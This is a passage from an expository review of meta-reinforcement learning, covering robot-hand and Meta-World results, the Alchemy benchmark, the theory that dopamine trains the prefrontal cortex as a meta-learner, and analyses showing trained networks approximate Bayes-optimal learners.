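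On the real robot hand, the best network completed all 43 moves of a full scramble in 2 of 10 attempts, and at least half of them in 6 of 10. Sensors inside the cube measured how its faces had turned in these attempts. When cameras had to supply this information too, the network completed half a scramble twice and never completed a full one.

The team used simulation, where they could repeat a test 10,000 times, to check whether the network learned during a run. The first flip of the cube took the longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, around 1.6 seconds faster than the first. But some of that gain may come from the hand getting a better grip, because each run began with the cube in a random position.

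Erasing the hidden state mid-run is a cleaner test, because it changes only the network's memory and not the hand, the cube or the physics. The next flips were much slower, and then the network sped up again. Akkaya and colleagues also changed the physics mid-run, which affected speed in a similar way and caused more failures. After they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then became rarer, but the network never did quite as well as in runs where the joint was broken from the start. They suggest that it may have locked in some of what it had learned about the healthy hand, or that it had less practice with the broken one.

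They also trained a small separate network to predict physical properties from the LSTM's memory. At the start of a run, it could not predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but within a few seconds it was right over 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, which probably matters less for turning the faces, it was right only 50–60% of the time.

Among networks trained on a simpler task, turning a plain block, the accuracy for block size rose from 68% with the least variety in training to 83% with the most. Together with the erasure test, this is strong evidence that the network learned about its surroundings through its hidden state, though it learned only the physics of a task it already knew.

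### New tasks for a robot arm

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) criticized the field in *Meta-World* for testing agents on very narrow families of tasks. In one popular test, the tasks differ only in the direction a simulated robot should run. They argued that an agent trained on such a family has little hope of quickly learning to open a door if it has never encountered one.

Meta-World contains 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg, and varies the positions of the objects within each task. In the ML10 test, an agent trains on 10 tasks and then has to learn five others from a little experience. In ML45, it trains on 45. The table shows the average success rates of RL² and MAML, which adapts by changing its weights.

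| | ML10: training tasks | ML10: new tasks | ML45: training tasks | ML45: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |

RL² learned its training tasks far better than MAML did, but this barely helped it with new ones. It succeeded on about a third of the new tasks, but this is not evidence of wide generalization, because the researchers chose the training tasks to resemble the new ones.

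The exact figures deserve some caution. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that undocumented changes to the benchmark's reward functions made results from different papers impossible to compare. On one task, the original reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the newer one has a maximum of 10. When they reran RL² and MAML with the newer rewards, they found no statistical difference between them on either test. Researchers still use the benchmark. *METTA* (2026) follows the standard set-up, in which the agent can see the goal's position in ML10 and ML45, so it mainly has to work out over several attempts which kind of task it faces.

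### A game that strong agents could not learn to learn

A success rate of 35% is hard to judge without knowing how well an ideal learner would have done with the same experience. Researchers can calculate this for bandits, but bandits are very simple. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presented a much richer game for which researchers could still work out nearly ideal play.

The player gets three stones and twelve potions in each round. Dipping a stone in a potion can change its size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player scores by dropping stones into a cauldron. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and stays the same for a lifetime of ten rounds. The next lifetime has another of 167,424 possible chemistries, but some rules never change. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects, so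 a player who sees red enlarge a stone can infer that green will shrink it.

The researchers trained two strong agents for 20 billion steps each, then froze their weights. The agents were IMPALA, which had an LSTM, and V-MPO, which had a transformer, a kind of network that uses a stored record of earlier steps.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Planner that is told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which has to infer the chemistry | 284.4 |
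| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, simplified game | 155.4 |
| Random use of potions | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

The random player picks a stone and dips it in potions at random until it is worth 15 points. The ideal observer scored almost twice as much as the random player, and only about four points less than the planner that knows the chemistry from the start. A player who draws the right inferences therefore loses little by not knowing the chemistry at first. Both trained agents scored close to the random player.

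To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers removed difficulties one at a time. V-MPO did no better in the simplified game, which replaces the three-dimensional scene with a list of stones and potions and needs no navigation. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last round than in the first, because by then it had worked out what they did. V-MPO's potion use did not fall. Its experiments had revealed enough to identify the chemistry, but it did not use this information. When the researchers supplied the chemistry as an additional input in the simplified game, V-MPO scored nearly as well as the ideal observer, so it could plan but had not learned to infer the chemistry from its experiments.

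In the simplified game, V-MPO improved greatly and came close to the ideal observer when its network was also trained to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present and which chemistry was in force. The network received no extra input during the test. As with the imitation of Gittins, it was capable of the right strategy but had not found it through reward alone.

Other methods later made progress on the game. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined a transformer with planning during play and reported significant improvements on the simplified version. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024), Sawyer, Ke and colleagues gave a text version to language models that were not specially trained for it. Some beat a simple memoryless strategy, which the 2021 agents had not managed. But most did not improve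 from round to round unless the researchers prompted them to summarize their observations.

### What held the agents back

The evidence is clearest about the outer loop. On the 50-armed bandit and the simplified Alchemy game, networks trained on rewards alone did far worse than networks given more information during training, and a larger network would not have been enough to make up the difference.

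Long lifetimes make training harder because the outer loop has to connect an early choice with a reward that may come much later. *Concurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a single attempt can already last several hundred steps, and a lifetime may contain many attempts. In the full version of Alchemy, a lifetime took about 4,500 steps. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because V-MPO did just as badly in the simplified game, which takes far fewer actions. Memory was not the obstacle in the 500-pull bandit either, since the imitator kept up with Gittins to the end. Still, Duan and colleagues expect extremely long lifetimes to also require better network designs.

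Narrow task families are a separate limit, because an agent can be excellent at recognizing which task in a family it faces and still fail on tasks outside that family. Training on a broader family can help, but it makes the outer loop's problem harder again. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found this tradeoff in agents that adapt by changing their weights. Agents trained on too narrow a range failed on slightly different tasks, while those trained on too wide a range could not specialize even when they had more steps to adapt.

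The robot hand team found a partial workaround for the problem. In their block-turning experiments, a network trained on a range of physics that widened as it improved learned faster than networks that faced a wide range from the start. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent later used an automated curriculum on a much larger scale. Hoppmann and Scholz place that agent at the end of a line of work that began with RL².

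## Does the prefrontal cortex learn in the same way?

Like the agents of 2016, animals have a memory, learn from reward and practise many related tasks. In 2018, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex much as an outer loop trains a recurrent network. The prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead and supports planning and flexible behaviour. According to the theory, after enough training it can learn a new task through changes in its activity alone. The paper's evidence is six computer simulations of earlier experiments, and it reports no new experiments on animals or people.

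### Why the standard model needed help

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the standard model, short bursts and dips of dopamine convey a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Unexpected juice causes a burst, and expected juice that doesn't arrive causes a dip. The signal changes the strength of synapses (the connections between neurons) in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, so that actions that went better than expected become more likely. The prediction error corresponds to the "advantage" that trained the 2016 agents, and the synapses correspond to the weights.

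Recordings from the prefrontal cortex fit this model poorly, though it has a lot of support. Neurons there track the animal's recent choices and rewards and keep an updated value for each option. Their activity alone appears to implement a complete reinforcement learning algorithm, and it is not obvious why a brain would need a second one.

One suggestion was that dopamine supports model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex supports model-based learning. A model-free learner repeats actions that led to reward, while a model-based learner uses its knowledge of the task to predict where each action will lead. But researchers then found that dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of how a task works, which a purely model-free system should not have.

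Wang and colleagues start from three premises, all of which other researchers had already proposed:

1. The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that connect to it, forms a recurrent network. It receives information about recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and predictions of reward.
2. Dopamine adjusts the synapses of this network through model-free reinforcement learning.
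3. The animal faces a series of related tasks.

The new claim is that these conditions together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm in the network's activity. On this account, dopamine acts mostly slowly, over many tasks, by shaping how the network responds to rewards. If this is right, the brain has two learning systems because one trains the other.

To test the idea, they trained LSTMs with the same outer algorithm as in 2016, froze the weights, and compared the networks with animals and people in published studies.

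### Tracking values and changing reward rates

The first simulation was based on an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets for juice. In the simulated task, a target's chance of reward grows while it goes unchosen. A target with a base rate of 0.1 gives a reward with a probability of about 0.47 after five choices of the other one, so it is worth returning to the poorer target occasionally. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards from each target, and their prefrontal neurons encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current values. The network behaved similarly, even at base rates left out of training, and its units encoded the same variables. The match between units and neurons is limited evidence that the two learn in the same way, because any network that solves this task has to keep that information somewhere.

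The second simulation was about the speed of learning. The running estimate described earlier, with constants of 0.9 and 0.1, has a learning rate of 0.1. If an arm's payout rate suddenly drops from 0.8 to 0.2, this estimate takes about seven pulls on average to fall below 0.5, while an estimate with a learning rate of 0.4 takes two. But if an arm pays steadily at 0.75, the faster estimate is much noisier, with a typical error of about 0.22 instead of 0.10. A good learner should therefore use a high rate when payouts are volatile (change often) and a low rate when they are stable.

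In 2007, Behrens and colleagues found that people playing a two-armed bandit learned faster in volatile periods than in stable ones. Activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, followed an ideal learner's estimate of the volatility.

In the 2018 simulation mentioned earlier, where the inner loop learned far faster than the outer one, Wang and colleagues trained their network on 40,000 lifetimes of 200 pulls with changing volatility. In the test, the better arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 throughout the stable half of each lifetime. In the volatile half, the arms had reward probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, which swapped every 25 pulls. The researchers estimated the network's learning rate by fitting a running-average rule to ten choices at a time. Like the volunteers, the network learned faster in the volatile half. Thirty-seven percent of its units tracked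 the volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the learning rate fell, so these units helped control the learning rate.

In a simpler version from 2016, volatility stayed the same within a lifetime but differed between lifetimes. Wang and colleagues found that a rule with an adjustable learning rate described the network's choices better than a rule with a fixed one. They found no such advantage when they ran the same analysis on a learner whose rate was fixed, so the result was not an artefact of the method. The network also had lower regret than that learner, even though the learner used the best fixed rate, 0.5.

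Earlier theories proposed special mechanisms for adjusting the learning rate. In these simulations, the ability to adjust it emerged from ordinary training, but only because the training included different levels of volatility. The researchers assume that people get equivalent experience from everyday life.

### Dopamine signals that reflect inference

The third simulation addressed the evidence that dopamine signals reflect knowledge of the task. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Only one side was rewarded at any time, and the rewarded side switched without warning. When the left target stopped giving a reward, a monkey could infer that the right one now would, before trying it. The dopamine response to the right target changed immediately. A learner that updates only the value of the action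 it has just taken would not change its prediction for the right target.

In the simulation, the recurrent network supplies the reward prediction. After training, its activity represents which side is being rewarded, so its prediction errors show the same effect. However, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less strongly to a change the monkeys had inferred than to one they had experienced, and the network did not reproduce this difference.

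### The two-step task

The fourth simulation is the most controversial. It used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. The player first chooses A or B. In the 2018 version, A leads to place X 80% of the time and to place Y otherwise, while B does the opposite. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

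Suppose a player chooses A, ends up in Y by an uncommon transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed it. A model-based learner infers that Y is currently the good place and switches to B, which usually leads there. The standard stay-probability test measures how often a player repeats its first choice after each kind of round.

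| Previous round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Uncommon transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

People and rats typically show at least some of the model-based pattern. The network did too, although the researchers had trained it with a model-free algorithm. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based planner (r² = 0.89). After the researchers removed what the model-based and model-free predictions had in common, the model-free predictions explained essentially none of the network's prediction errors. If the brain works similarly, model-based behaviour in the prefrontal cortex could come from model-free training by dopamine. The network had shown the same pattern of choices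 in 2016, in a version of the task where the good place stayed the same throughout a lifetime.

However, a player can produce this pattern without planning. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated two learners that do so.

- The "reward-as-cue" learner treats the last outcome as a signal. It learns habits such as "after a reward in Y, choose B" and never works out where B leads.
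- The "latent-state" learner keeps track of how likely it is that X is currently the good place. It then follows a fixed habit of choosing A if X looks better and B if Y does.

The second of these is also a very good strategy. In a simplified version of the task, a model-based learner won a reward in about 65% of rounds and an ordinary model-free learner in about 59%. The latent-state learner's reward rate did not differ significantly from the model-based learner's.

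Akam and colleagues found that even an ordinary model-free learner can appear model-based in the simplified task. A learner with a strong preference is more likely to be choosing the better option, which more often leads to a reward after a common transition. The learner then repeats the choice because of this preference, but the repetition looks like a response to the last round. A change to the statistical analysis corrects for this, but not for the two learned habits.

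In 2016, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they suspected their network was using a model-free strategy with a suitable representation of the task. In their 2018 reply, they could rule out the reward-as-cue strategy but not the latent-state strategy. A reward-as-cue learner responds only to the previous round, whereas the network's choices depended on several earlier rounds.

They therefore built a harder task that required planning, with 32 places and a fixed map of routes between them. Each lifetime had a new arrangement of rewards, which the network could see. There were over a billion possible arrangements, far more than the network could have seen in training. The network had five steps to process the arrangement and then five moves. It came close to the best possible score on new arrangements and beat a player that always took the shortest path to the largest reward. This is good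 evidence that model-free training can produce a network that plans, but it does not show that the two-step network was planning, or that rats plan when they show the same pattern.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a later version of the task, for animals, in which the common and uncommon transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, a habit of choosing B after a reward in Y stops working, but a planner that keeps track of the current transitions can still do well.

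### Harlow's monkeys

The fifth simulation used the experiment that gave "learning to learn" its name. In 1949, Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The objects swapped sides at random, but the food was always under the same object. After six choices, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. At first the monkeys took several attempts to learn each pair. After a few hundred pairs, they guessed on the first choice and were almost always right from the second onwards, even if the guess had been wrong.

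This is a better test of learning than the two-step task, in which a player might only have to recognize which of two familiar situations it is in. Here the objects are new each time, so the player has to store something about them.

Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. The network had to turn its view towards a cross in the centre and then towards one of two pictures. The test pictures came from a set of 1,000 that were not used in training. The best networks behaved like Harlow's trained monkeys, guessing on the first choice and choosing nearly perfectly afterwards. In the 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues mention a harder version that the same kind of system also solved. Only one picture stayed the same from round to round, and the network had to remember whether to choose it or avoid it.

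But only 14 of 50 networks, which differed in their random starting weights, reached this level, and the published learning curves average only those 14. In 2016, 26% of networks with a single LSTM succeeded, as did 43% of those with two. The successful networks of 2018 also took a median of 4,875 lifetimes to get from just above chance to their best performance. Monkeys needed far fewer pairs of objects, though the comparison is unfair because the networks started with no experience of seeing or choosing. The result shows that this kind of training can produce one-trial learning, but it does not explain how an animal acquires that ability so quickly.

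### Dopamine as an input

In the theory, the recurrent network needs input about the rewards the animal has received. This input could come from the taste of juice or from dopamine. If it comes from dopamine, then dopamine would both slowly change synapses and quickly signal the last outcome to the network.

The sixth simulation used this idea to reinterpret an experiment by Stopper and colleagues. Rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When the researchers blocked dopamine as food arrived from one lever, the rats came to choose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever had failed to pay out, the rats chose it more often. The usual explanation is that the artificial signal changed the rats' synapses.

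Wang and colleagues gave a network its prediction error as an input in place of the reward. They then artificially raised or lowered this input, and the network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats'. Since the network's weights were frozen, the shift came entirely from changes in its activity. The rat experiment alone therefore cannot establish whether dopamine was changing synapses or carrying information.

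### Why a match in behaviour is weak evidence

The researchers looked for robust qualitative effects and did not tune the networks to fit the data closely. This makes it less likely that they engineered the matches, but it also makes the test easier to pass. They also trained a separate network for each task, whereas an animal uses one brain for all of them.

A more general difficulty is that good learners tend to behave alike. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue that a meta-learned model can account for any behaviour that a Bayesian model can, which they present as a strength. It also means that if animals behave nearly optimally, a well-trained network will probably match their behaviour regardless of how their brains came to produce it.

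Binz and colleagues distinguish two uses of meta-learning in psychology: explaining how people get better at learning, and building a good learner to compare with people. The 2018 theory is a use of the first kind, because under it dopamine actually does the training. But five of the six simulations compare only learners that have finished training with trained animals or people. The sixth, of Harlow's task, also compares how performance develops during training.

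The simulations also treat nearly the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, although its regions differ in their cells and connections. More recent models focus on particular regions. For example, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) offers a meta-RL account of why that region is active both when people track surprises and when they have to control their own behaviour.

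### What experiments have found since

Wang and colleagues predicted that interfering with dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task should prevent or weaken model-based behaviour. They also predicted that, with the prefrontal cortex disabled, dopamine signals should no longer reflect knowledge of the task. The theory also implies that synaptic change in the prefrontal cortex matters for slow learning over many sessions, but that a trained animal can adapt from one choice to the next without such change.

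Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this last point in mice. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. The mice licked one of two spouts for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 rounds. Over many sessions, they learned to follow recent rewards. The researchers then intervened in three ways:

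- They blocked an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen, for three seconds after every choice, during 30 training sessions. These mice learned to use past rewards more slowly than the control group.
- They blocked the same enzyme in mice that had already learned the task. This had no detectable effect on their choices.
- They silenced the region's activity in trained mice, on about 13% of rounds. In those rounds, past rewards lost most of their influence on the choice.

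The theory implies this division of labour. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the simulations because the researchers interfered with synaptic change and activity separately.

This evidence has some limits. The second result is a null result from only five mice, and the method leaves some other kinds of synaptic change intact. Past rewards also regained most of their influence in the rounds after the silencing. If the mice had stored their memory of those rewards only in the silenced activity, they should have had to start again, much as the robot hand did after researchers erased its hidden state. Other brain regions probably held some of that memory. Hattori and colleagues likewise suggest that the silenced region works with others that maintain values.

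Researchers also disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex does. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments in rats. In Hattori's mice, however, silencing the region only in the seconds before a choice weakened the influence of past rewards.

In 2026, researchers were still looking for the fast learner in prefrontal activity. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) links learning to learn with changes in how that activity unfolds. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2018 model so that the network also learns which computations are worth the effort. In simple choice tasks, the network reproduced patterns of neural activity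 seen in macaques.

The evidence on dopamine is less favourable to the theory. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained mice on a two-step task and recorded their dopamine signals. A reward at one port lowered the dopamine response to the other port in the next round, so the signals reflected an inference about which port was currently better. This agrees with the third 2018 simulation.

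The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons at the moment when the mouse learned whether it had won a reward. This had no effect on its next choice. Their statistical analysis favoured "no effect" over "acts like a reward" by about 21 to 1. Inhibiting the neurons at that moment made no difference either. The same stimulation just after the first choice did make the mouse more likely to repeat that choice, which shows that the method worked.

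These results support half of the 2018 theory. Real rewards strongly affected what the mice did next, but the dopamine that accompanied them was not responsible, so the fast learning must have depended on something else. The results count against the idea behind the sixth simulation, that dopamine carries information about rewards to the recurrent network. If it did, artificial dopamine at the outcome should have changed the next choice. The results are still compatible with the main version of the theory, because the network could get information about rewards from the senses.

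Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose a different model, in which a recurrent network represents the cortex and a feedforward network represents the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next. Dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, which use the cortex's activity to choose actions. After training, the model adapts to changing rewards with its weights held constant, as the 2018 networks do. It also reproduces the stimulation results, because dopamine strengthens the action just before it, and at the outcome that action is a poke at the reward port, not the earlier choice between left and right.

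In both theories, slow changes to synapses enable the cortex to learn quickly through its activity, but the theories differ on whether the cortex trains on reward or on prediction. If it trains on prediction, its training is more like a language model's than like that of the 2016 agents. Hattori's experiment cannot show which theory is right, because blocking synaptic change would disrupt either kind of training.

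One way to separate them is to interfere with dopamine while animals are still learning how a task works, as the 2018 theory's first prediction suggests. Blanco-Pozo's mice were already highly trained. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) reports that prediction errors matched dopamine signals in mice but added almost nothing to predictions of their behaviour. But these mice had also trained for about ten days before the recordings began, and may already have learned to infer the state of the task. According to the 2018 theory, dopamine should matter most during those early days.

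## What algorithm do these networks end up running?

According to the 2018 theory of the prefrontal cortex, training produces a learning algorithm in a network's activity, but the theory doesn't specify which one. Researchers have found that artificial networks trained on simple tasks behave almost exactly like an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with the probability of each task in the training distribution and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. However, a network's memory is less neatly organized than such a learner's, and on harder tasks the network can stop behaving like one.

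### How Bayes' rule gets into the network

The argument is easiest to follow for a network that only makes predictions. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Each lifetime uses one coin from the bag, and the network gives a probability for heads before every toss without being told which kind of coin it has.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write the expected loss in such a problem as an average over tasks:

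*L(π) = Σ over M of p(M) × [ Σ over τ of P(τ | M) × ℓ(π, τ) ]*

- *M* is the task (here, the kind of coin), and *p(M)* is its probability in the training distribution, which serves as the prior.
- *τ* is a sequence of observations, and *P(τ | M)* is its probability in that task.
- *π* is the network's strategy, and *ℓ(π, τ)* is its loss on that sequence.

The outer loop cannot sum the loss over every task and sequence, so it samples a task, samples a sequence from that task, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

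The usual loss for predictions is the log-loss, *ℓ(π, τ) = −log π(τ)*, where *π(τ)* is the probability the network gave to the whole sequence. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If a coin lands heads, a network that gave heads a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a network that gave it 1/4 has a loss of two bits.

This loss depends on the sequence but not on which task produced it. The sum over tasks therefore reduces to a single distribution over sequences, the mixture:

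*P(τ) = Σ over M of p(M) × P(τ | M)*

The expected loss is then −Σ over *τ* of *P(τ)* log *π(τ)*, which splits into two parts:

*L(π) = H(P) + D(P ‖ π)*

*H(P)* is the entropy of the mixture, the unpredictability that no strategy can remove. *D(P ‖ π)* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the mixture's. It is never negative, and is zero only when the probabilities are the same. The best strategy therefore gives every sequence its probability under the mixture.

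A mixture sounds like a fixed average, but its predictions adapt. Bayes' rule gives its prediction for the next observation, *xₜ*, after the observations so far:

*P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = Σ over M of P(M | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | M, x₁…xₜ₋₁)*

The first factor on the right is the posterior, the probability of each task given the evidence. The second is the correct prediction for that task. The formula, called the posterior predictive, weights each task's prediction by the task's posterior probability.

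The network picks up this formula from its training data, without anyone programming it in. In 1,000 training lifetimes, about 500 use each kind of coin. The first toss lands heads in about 400 of the lifetimes with the 80% coin and about 100 of those with the 20% coin. Of the 500 lifetimes that start with heads, the second toss also lands heads in about 320 + 20 = 340, or 68%. To minimize its loss, the network therefore has to predict a 68% chance of heads after a first heads. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because after one heads the coin is 80% likely to be the 80% kind, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

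The derivation also explains why learning within a narrow family is fast. The mixture includes the true task with weight *p(M)*, so its total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor given the task by at most −log *p(M)*, however long the lifetime. This bound is one bit for the two coins and four bits for the sixteen Boolean functions of the 2001 experiments, if all sixteen are equally likely.

Ortega and colleagues argue that this kind of learning can also arise when nobody has designed a set of tasks. A network with a finite number of memory states that reads one endless stream of data must return to some state again and again. Each return works like a memory reset, after which the network has to work out what situation the stream is in. Training on the stream then resembles training on many tasks. Ortega and colleagues warn that designers cannot easily control what such a network learns to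 learn. Researchers have since applied similar Bayesian reasoning to language models, which also train on log-loss.

### From prediction to action

An agent also has to consider how its actions affect what it will find out. The task is a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a POMDP, so an optimal policy must depend on the history as well as the current observation.

This problem is much older than meta-RL. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, called it "a sort of meta-problem" and defined the best strategy relative to a distribution of environments, as the outer loop's objective does. Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit the basic solution to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. The solution combines the visible state of the environment with the information gathered so far into a "hyperstate". The hyperstate is fully observable, so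 the problem becomes an ordinary but very large MDP, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

In a bandit, the information gathered is the whole hyperstate. The value of an action then satisfies

*Q(a, b) = Σ over r of P(r | a, b) × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(a′, b′) ]*

where *b* is the information so far, *a* is an arm, *r* is its possible reward, *γ* is the discount factor and *b′* is the information after the agent has seen *r*. *Q* is zero when no pulls remain. The term with "max" includes the value of exploring, because a pull that reveals more makes the next choice better. In principle, this equation resolves the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. In practice, Duff and Barto note, the number of hyperstates to examine grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Meta-RL does not enumerate them. It uses the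 rewards from many sampled lifetimes to approximate the same policy.

Training on reward is essential here, because a different training signal can lead to a different algorithm. If a network is trained with log-loss to imitate experts who are told each task in advance, it learns to choose each action with the probability that an expert would choose it, given the evidence the network has seen. Ortega and colleagues show that this produces Thompson sampling. On the 11-armed bandit, an expert who knows the target never pulls the informative arm, so the imitator would not pull it either. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained a network to imitate the Gittins strategy, because a Gittins player does not know the task and has to explore.

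### What the learner has to remember

A case with two arms and two remaining pulls shows what a Bayes-optimal player needs in its memory. At the start, every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each arm. With this prior, the expected rate of an arm is

*(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)*

Arm A has had one win and one loss, and arm B is untried. Both expected rates are 0.5, so either arm is an equally good choice for a single pull. With two pulls, they differ:

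| First pull | Expected reward | After a win | After a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | stay with A, worth 0.6 | switch to B, worth 0.5 | 1.050 |
| B | 0.5 | stay with B, worth 0.667 | switch to A, worth 0.5 | 1.083 |

Wins and losses are equally likely on the first pull, so the total for B is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.5. Starting with B is better because a single result changes the estimate more for an untried arm. Both arms have an estimated rate of 0.5, so a player can only tell them apart if it also stores how much evidence each estimate is based on.

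The numbers of wins and losses on each arm are enough to choose the best action. If an arm wins with probability *q*, any sequence of *s* wins and *f* losses has probability *qˢ(1 − q)ᶠ*, so their order doesn't affect the posterior or the best action. With two arms, the four counts also add up to the number of pulls so far, so a player who knows the length of the lifetime can work out how many remain. After 20 pulls, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts.

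A Bayes-optimal strategy is optimal only on average over the prior. As Guez, Silver and Dayan note in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), a player following it may settle on a worse arm that looks better on the evidence so far. In the example above, a player who tries B and loses should switch to A, even though B may be the better arm.

### Testing trained networks against the ideal learner

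Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells to predict tosses of a coin whose bias was unknown. An ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so its possible states form a triangular grid, with one corner for no tosses and a new row for each toss. When the researchers plotted the LSTM's memory states in two dimensions, the points formed nearly the same shape.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues made a much more thorough comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They chose 14 tasks simple enough for an ideal solution to be available. Ten were prediction tasks with different kinds of random data, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten LSTMs on each task, with 20 steps in every lifetime.

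The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal learner's. The match held in examples that ran for 30 steps, ten more than in training. Separate training runs differed at first but converged on the same behaviour, which supports the idea that the training objective determines that behaviour.

The comparison is less exact for bandits than for predictions. The ideal bandit player used Gittins indices, which are nearly but not exactly optimal when lifetimes have a fixed length. The researchers also compared total rewards instead of individual choices, because several policies can be equally good. This makes some errors hard to detect. In the two-pull example, starting with the wrong arm lowers the total reward by only 0.033 coins on average.

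### Do they run the same algorithm?

Two learners can behave alike but work differently inside. To test for this, Mikulik and colleagues treated each learner as a state machine. Its memory is in some state, an input moves it to another state, and the state determines its output. One machine can simulate another if there is a way to translate every state of the second into a state of the first so that:

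1. the same input always takes both machines to matching states, and
2. matching states always produce the same output.

If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Real networks match only approximately, so the researchers measured the errors. They gave both learners the same inputs and trained a small separate network to translate one learner's states into the other's. The state error is the distance between the translated state and the other learner's actual state. To find the output error, they put the translated state into the other learner and compared the outputs.

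Translation from the LSTM to the ideal learner worked very well, with small errors in both states and outputs. In the opposite direction, the output errors were sometimes considerable. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTMs store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both leave the ideal learner with two heads and one tail, but they may leave an LSTM in two different states. A translator can map both states to the same counts by ignoring the order, but it cannot recover the right LSTM state from the counts because they do not contain the order.

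This explanation is plausible because the training objective doesn't reward a minimal memory. The method may also have contributed to the errors. The translator supplied only the few dimensions in which the LSTM's state varied most, and the researchers set the rest to their average values. If those other dimensions affected the output, averaging them would have changed it even with a perfect translation.

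On the bandits, even untrained networks had small state errors when the researchers translated their states into the ideal learner's. This is because a large network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every different history. Its state therefore records everything that has happened, and the translator can learn to do the counting itself. The researchers call this a "reservoir effect". Low state error is not enough to show that a network has learned to count. Its outputs must also match the ideal learner's, and the untrained networks' outputs did not.

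The results are good evidence that the trained LSTMs keep the information an ideal learner needs and use it in nearly the same way. They do not establish that the LSTMs search among possible actions. Even the ideal bandit player only looked up Gittins indices that the researchers had computed in advance.

### When the match breaks down

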